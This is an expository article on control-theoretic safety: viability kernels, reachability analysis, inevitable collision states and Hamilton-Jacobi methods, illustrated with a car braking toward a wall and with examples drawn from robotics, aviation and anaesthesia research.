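# Reachability, viability and predictive control as tests of whether an autonomous system can stay safe

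## Why a system within its limits can already be unsafe

Viability theory, reachability analysis and model predictive control are parts of control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems. Engineers use all three to work out whether a machine such as a car, an aircraft or a robot can still avoid failure, given how it moves and how hard it can brake, turn or climb. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some states satisfy every constraint but leave no way to avoid a later violation. A computer can test for such states while the machine runs, which lets it check the commands of a controller that nobody has proved safe.

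### States, inputs and limits

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the *state* as a set of variables sufficient to predict how the system will behave. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The *input* is what the controller can set from moment to moment within the limits of the machinery, which for the car means throttle and brake. The *disturbance* is everything else that affects the system, including wind, worn motors, other drivers and errors in the model itself. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state, the input and the disturbance. The *horizon* is how far ahead a prediction or check looks.

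The *constraint set* contains every state in which the system is currently within its limits, and the *failure set* contains all other states. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. Testing whether they are in the constraint set only requires comparing the gap between them with 30 metres. The test ignores closing speed, so it passes a wingman who is 31 metres from the lead aircraft and closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

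### A car driving at a wall

The simplest example is a car heading straight for a wall. Let *s* be its distance from the wall in metres, *v* its speed towards the wall in metres per second, and *u* its acceleration, which the controller can set anywhere between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. The car cannot steer, there is no disturbance for now, and the only limit is that *s* must not fall below zero. Control engineers call this system a double integrator, because acceleration is integrated once to give speed and again to give position. Hobbs and colleagues use it to introduce safe sets, as do LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, and Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*.

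Under full braking, *u* = −1, the car loses 1 m/s every second, so it stops from speed *v* in *v* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/2 metres. This is the shortest possible stopping distance, because any gentler input leaves the car going faster at every later moment. The highest safe speed at distance *s* is therefore √(2*s*), which is 4 m/s at 8 metres.

If the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 5 m/s, it is still inside the constraint set because it has not touched the wall. But it needs 12.5 metres to stop. After one second of full braking, it is 3.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 4 m/s. After two seconds, it hits the wall at 3 m/s, the lowest impact speed any controller could achieve.

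On a plane with distance along one axis and speed along the other, the curve *s* = *v*²/2 is a parabola, and it splits the constraint set in two:

- **Failed:** *s* < 0. The car has gone through the wall.
- **Doomed:** *s* ≥ 0, but the car is moving towards the wall and *s* < *v*²/2.
- **Safe:** *s* ≥ 0, and the car is either standing still, moving away, or at least *v*²/2 metres from the wall.

| Distance *s* (m) | Speed *v* (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | State |
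|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 4.5 | safe |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | safe, with nothing to spare |
| 8 | 5 | 12.5 | doomed |
| 20 | 6 | 18 | safe |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | doomed |
| 2 | −3 (moving away) | 0 | safe |
| −1 | 2 | – | failed |

Whether a car can stay safe depends on both its speed and the distance it has left to stop. This is why the fastest car in the table is safe while one at half its speed is doomed. The doomed region widens quickly as speed increases, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

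A system within its limits can already be unsafe because its momentum, or more generally its input's limited control over its state, can make a later violation unavoidable. Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states, which the paper *Inevitable collision states* defines as those from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the system follows, with obstacles fixed or moving. *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, by Kalisiak and van de Panne, uses the term "points of no return". LaValle notes that for systems without drift, which can stop where they are, the inevitable-collision region and the obstacles coincide.

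A doomed state can be far from any failure. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave full of twisting corridors. The plane may have clear air on every side and still have no sequence of actions that avoids a crash. In that case, every state inside the cave is doomed, and so is every state outside from which the plane cannot avoid entering. Safety here means staying within the limits, whether or not the machine finishes its job, so a car with no reverse gear in a dead-end alley is safe. It will never get out, but it can stop and stay there.

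### The safe operating envelope and the conditions behind it

A *safe set* is a set of states within the constraint set from which some controller can keep the system within every limit forever. Engineers commonly call such a set a "safe operating envelope" when they use it to limit what a machine may do. Without disturbance, the largest safe set is the viability kernel, which for the car is the whole region marked safe above.

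The requirement "for all future time" is hard to replace with a fixed horizon. A check that looks one second ahead passes the car at 8 metres and 5 m/s, because full braking keeps it off the wall for that second. A two-second check would detect this collision but could still miss those at higher speeds. At 50 metres and 12 m/s, the car can no longer avoid the wall, but under full braking it takes more than five seconds to hit it. In this example, a ten-second horizon would be enough if the car had a known top speed of 10 m/s, since full braking would either stop it or bring it to the wall within that time. In general, however, Derajić warns that a finite horizon alone does not certify safety for all time.

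An envelope is reliable only if the model used to compute it is accurate. The stopping bound assumes brakes that deliver 1 metre per second squared. If rain halves that, the car needs *v*² metres to stop, and the highest safe speed at 8 metres drops from 4 m/s to about 2.8 m/s. A car doing 4 m/s at that distance can no longer stop in time, although neither its distance nor its speed has changed.

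Engineers write assumptions of this sort into an *operational design domain*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the term as the operating conditions under which a given automated driving system "is specifically designed to function". The manufacturer sets those conditions, and the regulation lists some that the vehicle must recognise, including rain, fog, time of day, lane markings and the category of road. The envelope is a region of states, and a car may approach its edge many times in one trip. The operational design domain describes the conditions around the car under which the envelope is valid.

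The regulation also requires the vehicle to anticipate leaving its domain and to stop safely at the boundary. Anticipation matters because a car on the wet road that detects the rain only when it is 8 metres from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, can no longer stop in time.

According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee names the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failure. Those conditions include the assumed bounds on the disturbance as well as the weather. Critics sometimes object that guarantees promise "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard, but Hsu and colleagues call this a fundamental misreading. Their account answers the objection but leaves open how anyone knows that the conditions hold.

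### Why learned controllers raise the question

The braking parabola depends only on how distance and speed change, how hard the car can brake, and where the wall is. The limit at 8 metres is therefore 4 m/s whether the driver is a careful human or a neural network.

This independence is useful because engineers find learned controllers hard to verify in advance. Hobbs and colleagues cite some efforts to build provably safe neural-network controllers, but say that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees. Schoellig and colleagues compare learning methods and list "none intrinsic" as the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error without a model of the dynamics. Testing is a poor substitute for such guarantees where safety standards are strict. In commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues explain,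 designers must address every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would take some 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

Engineers can check each state and command against the envelope without understanding the controller. A safety filter does this at runtime and intervenes when a command would take the system out of the envelope. A more complex controller does not make the check harder to verify, and engineers need not verify it again when they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues still caution that such a check should supplement confidence in the controller, not replace it.

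The physics alone determines whether *some* controller could keep the car safe. In practice, safety also depends on the controller that acts near the edge, which is why Hobbs and colleagues treat safety as a property of a system together with its control law. If the car's reserve controller never brakes harder than half strength, it can keep the car safe only from states with *s* ≥ *v*², even on a dry road.

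### Accepting a doomed state, rejecting a safe one

An evaluator here is any person or program that judges whether a system in a given state can still stay safe. It can wrongly accept a state in which the system can no longer stay safe, or wrongly reject one in which it still can.

A plausible rule of thumb can reject safe states and accept unsafe ones. *Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, assuming constant speeds. Suppose the evaluator accepts any state with at least 2 seconds to collision. At 1 metre and 1 m/s, it computes 1 second and rejects the state, though the car could stop in half a metre. At 13 metres and 6 m/s, it computes about 2.2 seconds and accepts the state, though the car needs 18 metres to stop. The rule's boundary is the straight line *s* = 2*v*, while the true boundary is a parabola. The two cross at 8 metres and 4 m/s, so the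 rule is too strict below that speed and too lenient above it.

Accepting a state from which failure is unavoidable is a worse error than rejecting a safe one. Kalisiak and van de Panne computed approximate envelopes for systems including a steerable car on a track. They sampled states, labelled each as controllable or not, and gave any new state the label of its nearest sample. This method made both kinds of error near the boundary. Wrongly rejecting states made the envelope more conservative, but wrongly accepting them could lead the car without warning into a state from which it could not recover. Because the envelope was approximate, the algorithm also needed a rule for choosing the least harmful input once the car was outside it. Neural networks pose the same risk because, as Derajić notes, a small error near the boundary can change an unsafe state's label to safe.

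Rejecting safe states is also a problem, because it can keep a system from doing its job. A robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that it may not satisfy some customers. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations of the inevitable-collision region are either overly conservative, and so reject safe states, or fail to provide proper guarantees, and so may accept unsafe ones.

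Given the choice, they usually aim for an *inner approximation*, an estimate of a safe set that may leave out safe states but contains no unsafe ones. For the car, an evaluator can get an inner approximation of the dry-road envelope by assuming the wet-road brakes at all times and so accepting only states with *s* ≥ *v*². A car that can stop in *v*²/2 metres can also stop in *v*², so every accepted state is safe. However, this limits the car to about 2.8 m/s at 8 metres, where 4 m/s would have been safe. Kalisiak and van de Panne suggest shrinking a computed envelope by a small percentage, which they had not yet tried. That gives an inner approximation only if the shrinkage exceeds the error at every point of the boundary, and someone has to establish that separately.

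Accepting only safe states is also not quite enough for a runtime check. Suppose an evaluator accepts the car only when it is at least 8 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s or less. Every state it accepts is safe. But if the car is 8 metres away and moving at 3 m/s, no controller can keep it in the accepted set, because even full braking stops it 3.5 metres from the wall, which is safe but outside the set. The set *s* ≥ *v*² avoids this problem, because braking at half strength keeps the car within it.

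Safety differs from stability, which concerns whether a system settles at a resting point or stays near it. A car that keeps moving back and forth between 5 and 10 metres from the wall is safe, even though it never settles. A controller that would carry the car through the wall and back before it settled a metre short is stable but unsafe. Hsu and colleagues add that neither property guarantees the other, though a stability proof can supply a safe set when it identifies a region that the system never leaves and that contains no failure states.

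A few lines of algebra gave the car's envelope because the problem has only two state variables and one wall. Realistic machines need computation, and the methods differ in what they compute. Viability theory defines the full set of states from which a system can stay safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates that set numerically, even for the worst disturbance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Forward reachable sets enclose every state the system could reach under one given controller. Model predictive control searches for a single plan that starts at the current state, stays safe and ends in a known safe set. Control barrier functions reduce the check to a condition on the input at the current state. Neural networks can approximate sets that would take too much computation to find exactly.

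## The viability kernel: all states from which safety can be kept

The braking parabola relied on knowing that full braking is the best the car can do. For most machines nobody knows the best response in advance, so a general definition of the safe region cannot depend on it. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and others have developed since 1976, defines the region as all states from which some way of staying safe exists. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) describes the theory as a mathematical translation of the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" is the range of ways a system might evolve, and "necessity" is the requirement that it never leave its constraint set.

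### A set of velocities at each state

An ordinary differential equation assigns each state one velocity, meaning the rate of change of the whole state. A *differential inclusion*, written *x*′(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*)), assigns each state *x* a set *F*(*x*) of possible velocities, and a trajectory may follow any of them at each moment. For the car, the distance *s* shrinks at rate *v* whatever the driver does, but the speed *v* can change at any rate from −1 to 1. So *F*(*s*, *v*) contains every pair (−*v*, *u*) with *u* between −1 and 1.

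Let *K* be the constraint set. Its *viability kernel* is the set of states in *K* from which at least one trajectory stays in *K* for ever:

Viab(*K*) = { *x*₀ ∈ *K* : some input signal *u*(·) keeps *x*(*t*) in *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }.

The definition requires at least one trajectory from each state to stay in *K*. If it required *every* trajectory to do so, it would give the *invariance kernel*, which is empty for the car because a driver who keeps accelerating towards the wall will hit it from any distance.

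Aubin and colleagues call this an inverse approach. In viability theory, one fixes the property first and then looks for all the starting states that allow it, whereas a simulation starts from one state and computes what happens next. The theory also yields a *regulation map*, which lists for each state the inputs that keep the system viable.

### Checking the boundary instead of simulating

Testing the definition directly would mean examining infinitely many trajectories of infinite length. When the controller is fixed, so that *x*′ = *f*(*x*), a necessary and sufficient condition removes the need for this. *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem* (Eftekharinasab and Horidko, 2024) traces the problem to Bouligand in 1932 and the first such condition to Nagumo in 1942. Bony and Brezis independently rediscovered it around 1970.

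The condition uses the *contingent cone* *T*_K(*x*), which is roughly the set of directions that do not point out of *K* at *x*. More precisely, a direction *d* belongs to the cone if there are arbitrarily small steps *h* for which the distance from *x* + *hd* to *K* is negligible compared with *h*. In the interior of *K*, every direction belongs to the cone. On a smooth edge, the cone contains the directions that point inwards or along the edge.

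A set *K* is weakly forward invariant if at least one solution from each state in *K* remains there. According to Nagumo's theorem, as stated in Raynaud, Maghenem and Hably (2025), a closed set *K* has this property if and only if *f*(*x*) lies in *T*_K(*x*) at every boundary point *x*. The theorem assumes that *f* is continuous and that solutions do not run off to infinity in finite time, which cannot happen if *K* is bounded.

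Suppose the car's controller always brakes at a rate equal to its speed, *u* = −*v*, and consider the set of states with 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 1 and *s* ≥ *v*. On the edge *s* = *v*, distance and speed fall at the same rate, so the state moves along the edge. At *v* = 1 the speed is falling, so the state moves inwards, and at *v* = 0 it stays still. The controller therefore keeps the car in this set. For example, a car that starts 1 metre from the wall at 1 m/s keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it.

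"Weakly" is needed because a continuous *f* can allow several solutions from one state. If *x*′ = √|*x*| and *K* is the set *x* ≤ 0, the velocity at the boundary is zero and the condition holds. From *x* = 0 the system may stay at 0 or leave *K* along *x* = *t*²/4. The usual way to exclude this is to require *f* to be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, the velocities at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. Each state then has only one solution.

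For a system with a choice of inputs, Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theory*, calls *K* a *viability domain* if, at every *x* in *K*, at least one of the available velocities *F*(*x*) is also in *T*_K(*x*). By the viability theorem, a closed *K* meets this tangency condition if and only if every state in *K* has a trajectory that stays in *K*. Maderner states the theorem for control systems under assumptions that include a continuous *f*, a closed graph for the map from states to available inputs, and convex velocity sets. The standard version also requires velocities to grow at most linearly with the size of the state.

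Convexity means that any mixture of two possible velocities is also possible. Without it, the theorem can fail. For example, suppose a system on a line moves left at speed 1 when *x* > 0, moves right at speed 1 when *x* < 0, and can do either at zero. The tangency condition holds everywhere from −1 to 1, but no trajectory can start at zero because the system can neither leave zero nor stay there. If every velocity from −1 to 1 is possible at zero, the system can stay there.

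The tangency condition gives the same parabola for the car. The margin *s* − *v*²/2 changes at rate −*v* − *vu*, or −*v*(1 + *u*), which is never positive while the car moves towards the wall and is zero only when *u* = −1. So on the parabola, full braking is the only input that keeps the car safe. Beyond the parabola, the margin is already negative and cannot grow while the car moves forward, so the car will hit the wall whatever the input.

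Under the theorem's assumptions, the viability kernel is the largest closed viability domain inside the constraint set. The theorem does not provide a method for computing the kernel.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

The standard algorithm for computing the kernel comes from Patrick Saint-Pierre's work in 1994. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, write it for a system that moves in discrete steps. Start with *K*₀ = *K*. In each round, keep only the states that have at least one successor in the current set:

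*K*ₙ₊₁ = { *x* ∈ *K*ₙ : some input takes *x* to a state in *K*ₙ }.

The procedure stops when a round deletes no states. Every remaining state then has a successor that also remains, so the system can stay among them forever.

The viability kernel can be computed by hand for a car whose speed *v* and distance *s* are whole numbers. At each step, its next speed *v*′ is *v* − 1, *v* or *v* + 1, and its next distance is *s* − *v*′. The constraint set contains every state with *s* ≥ 0. The table gives the smallest distance at each speed from which the car can stay in this set.

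| Speed *v* | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

At speed 4, the slowest possible next speed is 3. From distances 0, 1 and 2, every successor is through the wall, so round 1 deletes those states. Distances 3 and 4 remain after round 1 because braking leads to distances 0 and 1 at speed 3. Round 1 also deletes those successors, so round 2 deletes distances 3 and 4. Round 3 deletes distance 5 because braking leads to distance 2 at speed 3, which round 2 deleted. From distance 6, braking leads to distance 3 at speed 3, which is never deleted. The smallest remaining distance at speed 4 is therefore 0 at the start and 3, 5, 6 and 6 after rounds 1 to 4.

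The algorithm can't stop just because one row has settled, since the row for speed 5 is still changing in round 4. If the car has a top speed of 4, round 4 deletes nothing and the calculation ends. With no top speed, the calculation never ends because some faster row is always still changing, although the pattern *v*(*v* − 1)/2 is clear by round 4. On a finite grid, the algorithm must stop because every round except the last deletes at least one state.

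The finished table also gives the regulation map, even though the algorithm has no built-in rule for braking. With no top speed, a car at speed 4 must brake if it is 6 to 9 units from the wall. At 10 to 14 units it may brake or hold its speed, and at 15 or more it may also accelerate.

### When the computed kernel contains doomed states

The whole-number car can stop from speed 4 in 6 units, but the continuous car needs 8 metres, because the whole-number car drops to its new speed before it moves. An engineer who used this table for the real car would treat 7 metres from the wall at 4 m/s as safe, but the car would hit the wall.

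Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, identify three ways in which the original algorithm, when it approximates a continuous system, can accept states from which the system cannot stay safe. The formula for one time step may be inexact, as it is here. The system may leave the constraint set between two steps and return before the second. Successors also rarely land exactly on a grid point, so the algorithm accepts any that land near a surviving point, even if they are unsafe themselves. Saint-Pierre proved that, under suitable conditions, these errors vanish as the grid spacing and the time step shrink, but the proof does not guarantee that any particular grid is free of them.

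Bouguerra and colleagues use an exact step, check the path between steps, and choose a grid on which every successor is also a grid point. For the car, the exact step uses the average of the old and new speeds, so *s*′ = *s* − (*v* + *v*′)/2. Over successive iterations, the shortest safe distance at speed 4 is then 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5, 8 and 8, and the final value is the true stopping distance.

Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, use interval arithmetic to enclose every trajectory that starts in a box of states. Their example is a car with weak acceleration on a hilly road with a cliff at each end. They begin with small ellipses around positions where the car can rest. At every point on the edge of each ellipse, some input moves the state strictly inwards, which proves that the ellipse lies in the kernel. (Control barrier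 functions use a related condition.) Finding the ellipses took 10 seconds. Enlarging them took another 1 hour 23 minutes and sorted the boxes into proved viable, proved not viable and undecided. That is a long time for two state variables, but the method guarantees that rounding and grid errors cannot cause a non-viable state to be accepted.

### Surviving for a while, and reaching a target

The states that remain after *n* rounds of deletion form the *finite-horizon* kernel for *n* steps, the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits for that long. The state of the whole-number car at distance 5 and speed 4 remains in the set after two rounds. The car can brake to distance 2 at speed 3 and then to distance 0 at speed 2, but it hits the wall at the next step.

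Each finite-horizon kernel contains the infinite-horizon one, so the algorithm starts with a set that may be too large and shrinks it toward the true kernel. Stopping before the set converges, to save computing time, therefore leaves in states from which the system cannot stay safe indefinitely. Sometimes the set converges quickly. In one double-integrator example, Maidens and colleagues found that the finite-horizon kernel stopped changing within 16 steps.

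Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, note that the infinite-horizon kernel is also called the maximal controlled invariant set, and that the finite-horizon kernel is useful even when the infinite-horizon one is empty. For example, a drone that must keep its battery above 10 per cent, but cannot recharge and uses some power even at rest, has an empty infinite-horizon kernel. Its ten-minute kernel can still be large, which may be enough for a ten-minute flight.

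A *capture basin* is the set of states from which the system can reach a given target in finite time without breaking a limit on the way. It can contain states outside the kernel. For example, if the target is "within 1 metre of the wall, at any speed", the car at 8 metres and 5 m/s can reach it but cannot avoid hitting the wall immediately afterwards. Monnet and colleagues prove that if the whole target lies in the kernel, so does its capture basin, because the system can steer to the target and then use whatever input keeps it safe from there. They used this result to enlarge their ellipses.

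### Failure that can happen and failure that must happen

Reachability analysis often works backwards from the failure set instead of from the constraint set. Whether it gives the same answer depends on the order of "for some" (∃) and "for all" (∀). A state is in the kernel if

∃ input signal, ∀ time *t*: *x*(*t*) is in the constraint set.

To negate a statement of this form, swap the quantifiers and negate the condition. A state is outside the kernel if

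∀ input signals, ∃ time *t*: *x*(*t*) is in the failure set.

From any state outside the viability kernel, the system fails whatever the controller does, although some inputs may delay failure longer than others. These states form the *minimal backward reachable tube* of the failure set. "Tube" means that the system reaches the failure set at some time within the horizon, whereas a reachable set, in the strict sense, concerns arrival at one exact time. "Minimal" means that the input is chosen to keep as many states as possible out of the tube. The kernel and this tube are complements, so computing one gives the other.

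*Maximal* reachability replaces "for all inputs" with "for some input". Applied to the failure set, it gives the states from which the system *could* fail. For the car, that is every state, since a driver can always head for the wall, so the result doesn't help decide whether the car can still be kept safe.

Applying maximal reachability to the constraint set does not fix this. The maximal reachable set at time *t* contains the states from which some input puts the system inside its limits at exactly that time, even if it leaves them earlier. From 8 metres and 5 m/s under constant full braking, the car's distance from the wall is 8 − 5*t* + *t*²/2. In the equations, the car passes through the wall at 2 seconds and comes back out at 8 seconds. Its starting state is therefore in the maximal reachable set of the constraint set at *t* = 8, although the car cannot avoid hitting the wall.

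Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012) showed in *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* how to build the kernel from these sets. They compute the maximal reachable set for one short step, intersect it with the constraint set, and repeat from the result. This requires a trajectory to be within its limits at every step, and in discrete time it gives exactly the finite-horizon kernel. In continuous time, the state could leave the constraint set and return between steps, so they first shrink the set by the greatest distance the state can travel in one step. This gives an inner approximation of the kernel.

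### Linear systems with more than four state variables

This reformulation was useful because grids quickly become too large as variables are added. With 45 points per variable, four variables require about 4 million grid points and seven require about 370 billion. Grid methods were impractical beyond three or four variables. For linear systems, however, researchers already had fast algorithms that compute maximal reachable sets by following shapes through the dynamics instead of filling the space with points.

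The shape used to represent the kernel determines both speed and accuracy. Polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides) can give the exact answer, but the number of corners can multiply at each step, and Maidens and colleagues found them infeasible above four dimensions. An ellipsoid needs only a centre and a matrix, however many steps the computation takes. But the intersection of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so Kaynama and colleagues replace it at each step with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. Every replacement discards some safe states, so they repeat the computation in several directions and take the union of the results.

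They measured the loss on a double integrator by comparing the result with a fine grid solution. The method missed safe states equal to 8.7 per cent of the grid's points with 13 time steps, and 2.4 per cent with 377. On a four-variable model of a cruising Boeing 747, they computed the kernel for a two-second horizon in about 10 minutes, while a grid method took 5.4 hours.

Kaynama and colleagues' seven-dimensional example concerned rocuronium, a muscle relaxant used in anaesthesia. The model came from clinical data on more than 80 patients, and the task was to hold the drug's effect near its target for a 30-minute operation, with a limited infusion rate. The computation took 986 seconds. Only 15 of the 30 directions they tried gave a non-empty ellipsoid, and they had no grid solution to compare against, so they could not tell how much of the kernel the other 15 had missed. They concede that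 the method may be excessively conservative over long horizons, and 90 steps is long because the error accumulates at each step.

Maidens and colleagues reduced this problem with *support vectors*, the points of a set that lie furthest in chosen directions. Joining points on the kernel's boundary gives an inner approximation, and the planes that touch the kernel there give an outer one, so the gap between them bounds the error. They applied the method to a six-dimensional model of the anaesthetic propofol in a child, where the computation took 693 seconds, and to a 20-dimensional model of a heated rod. In the propofol model, states with little drug in the slowly filling tissues were not viable, because the permitted infusion rate could not raise the concentration in time. The patient therefore needs a larger initial dose before the rate limit applies. Maidens and colleagues also proposed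 that, at runtime, the system should sound an alarm and switch to a fallback mode if the patient's state leaves the computed kernel.

Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014), in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, built a set inside the viability kernel from sampled states instead of propagating sets step by step. From a state known to be viable, their algorithm picks a random direction and finds where that ray leaves the constraint set. It then searches along the ray by repeated halving for the furthest state it can prove viable. To prove a state viable, it solves an optimisation problem to find a sequence of inputs that keeps the system within the limits, with allowances for what happens between sampling times and for numerical error. The convex hull of the points found (the smallest convex set containing them) lies inside the kernel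 because the dynamics are linear and the constraints convex. If two starting states can each be kept safe, any mixture of them can be kept safe by mixing their inputs in the same proportions.

They tested it on a quadrotor with twelve state variables: position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change. For two seconds, the vehicle had to stay between 1 and 7 metres above the ground, fly no faster than 5 m/s and keep roll and pitch within 45 degrees. Computing each new corner of the inner approximation took about 3 seconds, and computing each face of the outer one took about 5. At that rate, computing just the 3,000 corners in the largest run would take about two and a half hours.

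The algorithm is feasible in twelve dimensions, but a close fit there still takes a lot of computation. In *n* dimensions, the missing volume shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −2/(*n* − 1), where *N* is the number of corners, apart from a fixed remainder due to sampling in time. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many corners in two dimensions and about 45 times as many in twelve. According to Kaynama and colleagues, no method that samples points from the boundary can converge at a faster rate.

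All these guarantees are for linear models without disturbance. The quadrotor model is accurate only near hover. Both flight examples cover only two seconds, so the computed set may include states from which safety cannot be kept for three.

Splitting a large system into smaller ones also saves computation, but it can classify unsafe states as safe. Kaynama and Oishi give a two-variable example in which *x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *u* and *x*₂′ = *x*₂ − *u*, with both variables and the input limited to between −1 and 1. Considered separately, each variable can stay within its limits from any starting value in that range, so the separate analyses give the whole square as safe. But at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, keeping *x*₁ within its limits requires *u* = −1, while keeping *x*₂ within its limits requires *u* = 1. The input cancels out of the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂, which grows exponentially unless it starts at zero, so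 the true infinite-horizon kernel is only the diagonal *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0. Splitting is exact when the parts evolve independently and have separate inputs and constraints.

### Inevitable collision states

When collision is the only constraint, the inevitable collision states of robotics are the states in the constraint set that lie outside the kernel, but roboticists usually compute them differently. Since no program can check every possible manoeuvre, their methods usually test a short list of evasive ones, such as braking, circling for an aircraft that cannot stop, or matching the velocity of a moving obstacle. If every manoeuvre on the list leads to a collision, the method labels the state inevitable. This is conservative, provided any manoeuvre accepted as safe stays safe for ever, but with a poorly chosen list the method can label most of the state space inevitable. The kernel algorithm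 needs no list because it considers every input on its grid at every step, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Viability theory also covers constraints other than avoiding collisions. Bouguerra and colleagues simulated a robot with two position and two velocity variables in seven scenarios. In some, it had to keep a moving target in view or stay hidden from patrols, and in others it could not fly below a minimum speed. Computing each kernel in advance took 6 to 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop. During the run, the robot looked up its permitted inputs in the regulation map and chose one, sometimes at random. It never broke a constraint.

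Moving obstacles require time as an extra state variable. Guaranteeing safety for ever then requires an endless forecast of their motion, but a computer can store only a finite stretch of time. Bouguerra and colleagues handle obstacles that eventually stop or leave, and obstacles that repeat the same motion, such as a revolving door. In both cases, the robot's guarantee depends on knowing the obstacles' future motion exactly. Pedestrians' motion can't be predicted that precisely, so for such settings some researchers settle for *passive safety*, which guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

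### A robot that never moves

The viability kernel includes the state of a robot parked in an empty room with its motors off, because the robot can stay within its limits forever by not moving. The definition doesn't require the robot to do anything useful.

One response is to include the system's purpose in the constraints. Bouguerra and colleagues required their simulated aircraft to keep a minimum speed, which removes every parked state from the constraint set. But an aircraft that circles the same corridor forever still satisfies this constraint. Standing still is also sometimes not viable. In their trash-compactor scenario, an obstacle descends to the floor and crushes any robot that stays underneath.

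Testing whether a system can also reach its destination requires calculating the destination's capture basin. The car stuck in its dead-end alley is in the viability kernel but not in the capture basin of its own garage. In several of Bouguerra and colleagues' scenarios, the robot chose the input from the regulation map that brought it closest to its goal, and it reached the goal even when it had to pass patrolling sentinels. But the regulation map guaranteed only that the robot would stay within its limits, and in a differently shaped room the same rule for choosing inputs could leave it stuck behind a wall a metre from its goal.

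## Safety against the worst disturbance: the Hamilton-Jacobi value function

The viability kernel shows whether a car can stop in time if nothing interferes. When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3.8 m/s, it needs 7.22 metres to stop, so it is in the kernel. But a slope, a tailwind or worn brakes can change its acceleration, say by up to 0.2 m/s². In the worst case, full braking then takes only 0.8 m/s off its speed each second, and the car needs just over 9 metres to stop.

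Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes which states stay safe under every disturbance up to a stated bound. It is named after the partial differential equation that engineers solve to find these states. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, list its advantages: it works for nonlinear systems, allows for disturbances and can represent sets of any shape.

### A game against the disturbance

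The method treats the disturbance as an imaginary opponent's choice. The controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set, and the opponent tries to drive it in. Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, pioneered the study of such contests, called differential games. Hsu and colleagues recount that Isaacs distinguished *games of kind*, which a player wins or loses, from *games of degree*, in which the players compete over a number.

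Isaacs showed that any game of kind, which has a yes-or-no outcome, can be recast as a game of degree, which has a numerical one. In a pursuit game, the number is how close the pursuer gets to the evader. The pursuer wins if that distance is below the capture radius, and the best strategies for the game of degree are also best for the game of kind. Using a number helps because a computer can track how it changes from one state to the next, which it can't do with a yes or no.

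The safety margin *g*(*x*) is negative in the failure set and non-negative elsewhere. The car's margin is its distance from the wall, *s*. For two aircraft, it could be the distance between them minus the required separation. The controller maximizes the smallest margin over the whole run, and the opponent minimizes it. The *safety value function*, *V*(*x*), is the smallest margin over a run that starts at *x* when both play their best. If *V*(*x*) is at least zero, the controller can keep a system that starts at *x* safe.

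Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes studied a discrete-time version of the problem in 1971 under the name "minimax reachability". They asked which starting states allow a controller to keep a system within a given sequence of sets, whatever a bounded disturbance does. Bertsekas extended the question to an infinite horizon in 1972.

### Who moves first

The rules of the game must also specify what each player knows about the other's choices, because this can decide who wins. Suppose a car is drifting towards the edge of the road, and the opponent can trigger a fault that reverses the steering at any moment. If the controller knows before it acts whether the steering is reversed, it can always turn away from the edge. But if the opponent chooses after seeing the steering command, it can reverse any turn away from the edge.

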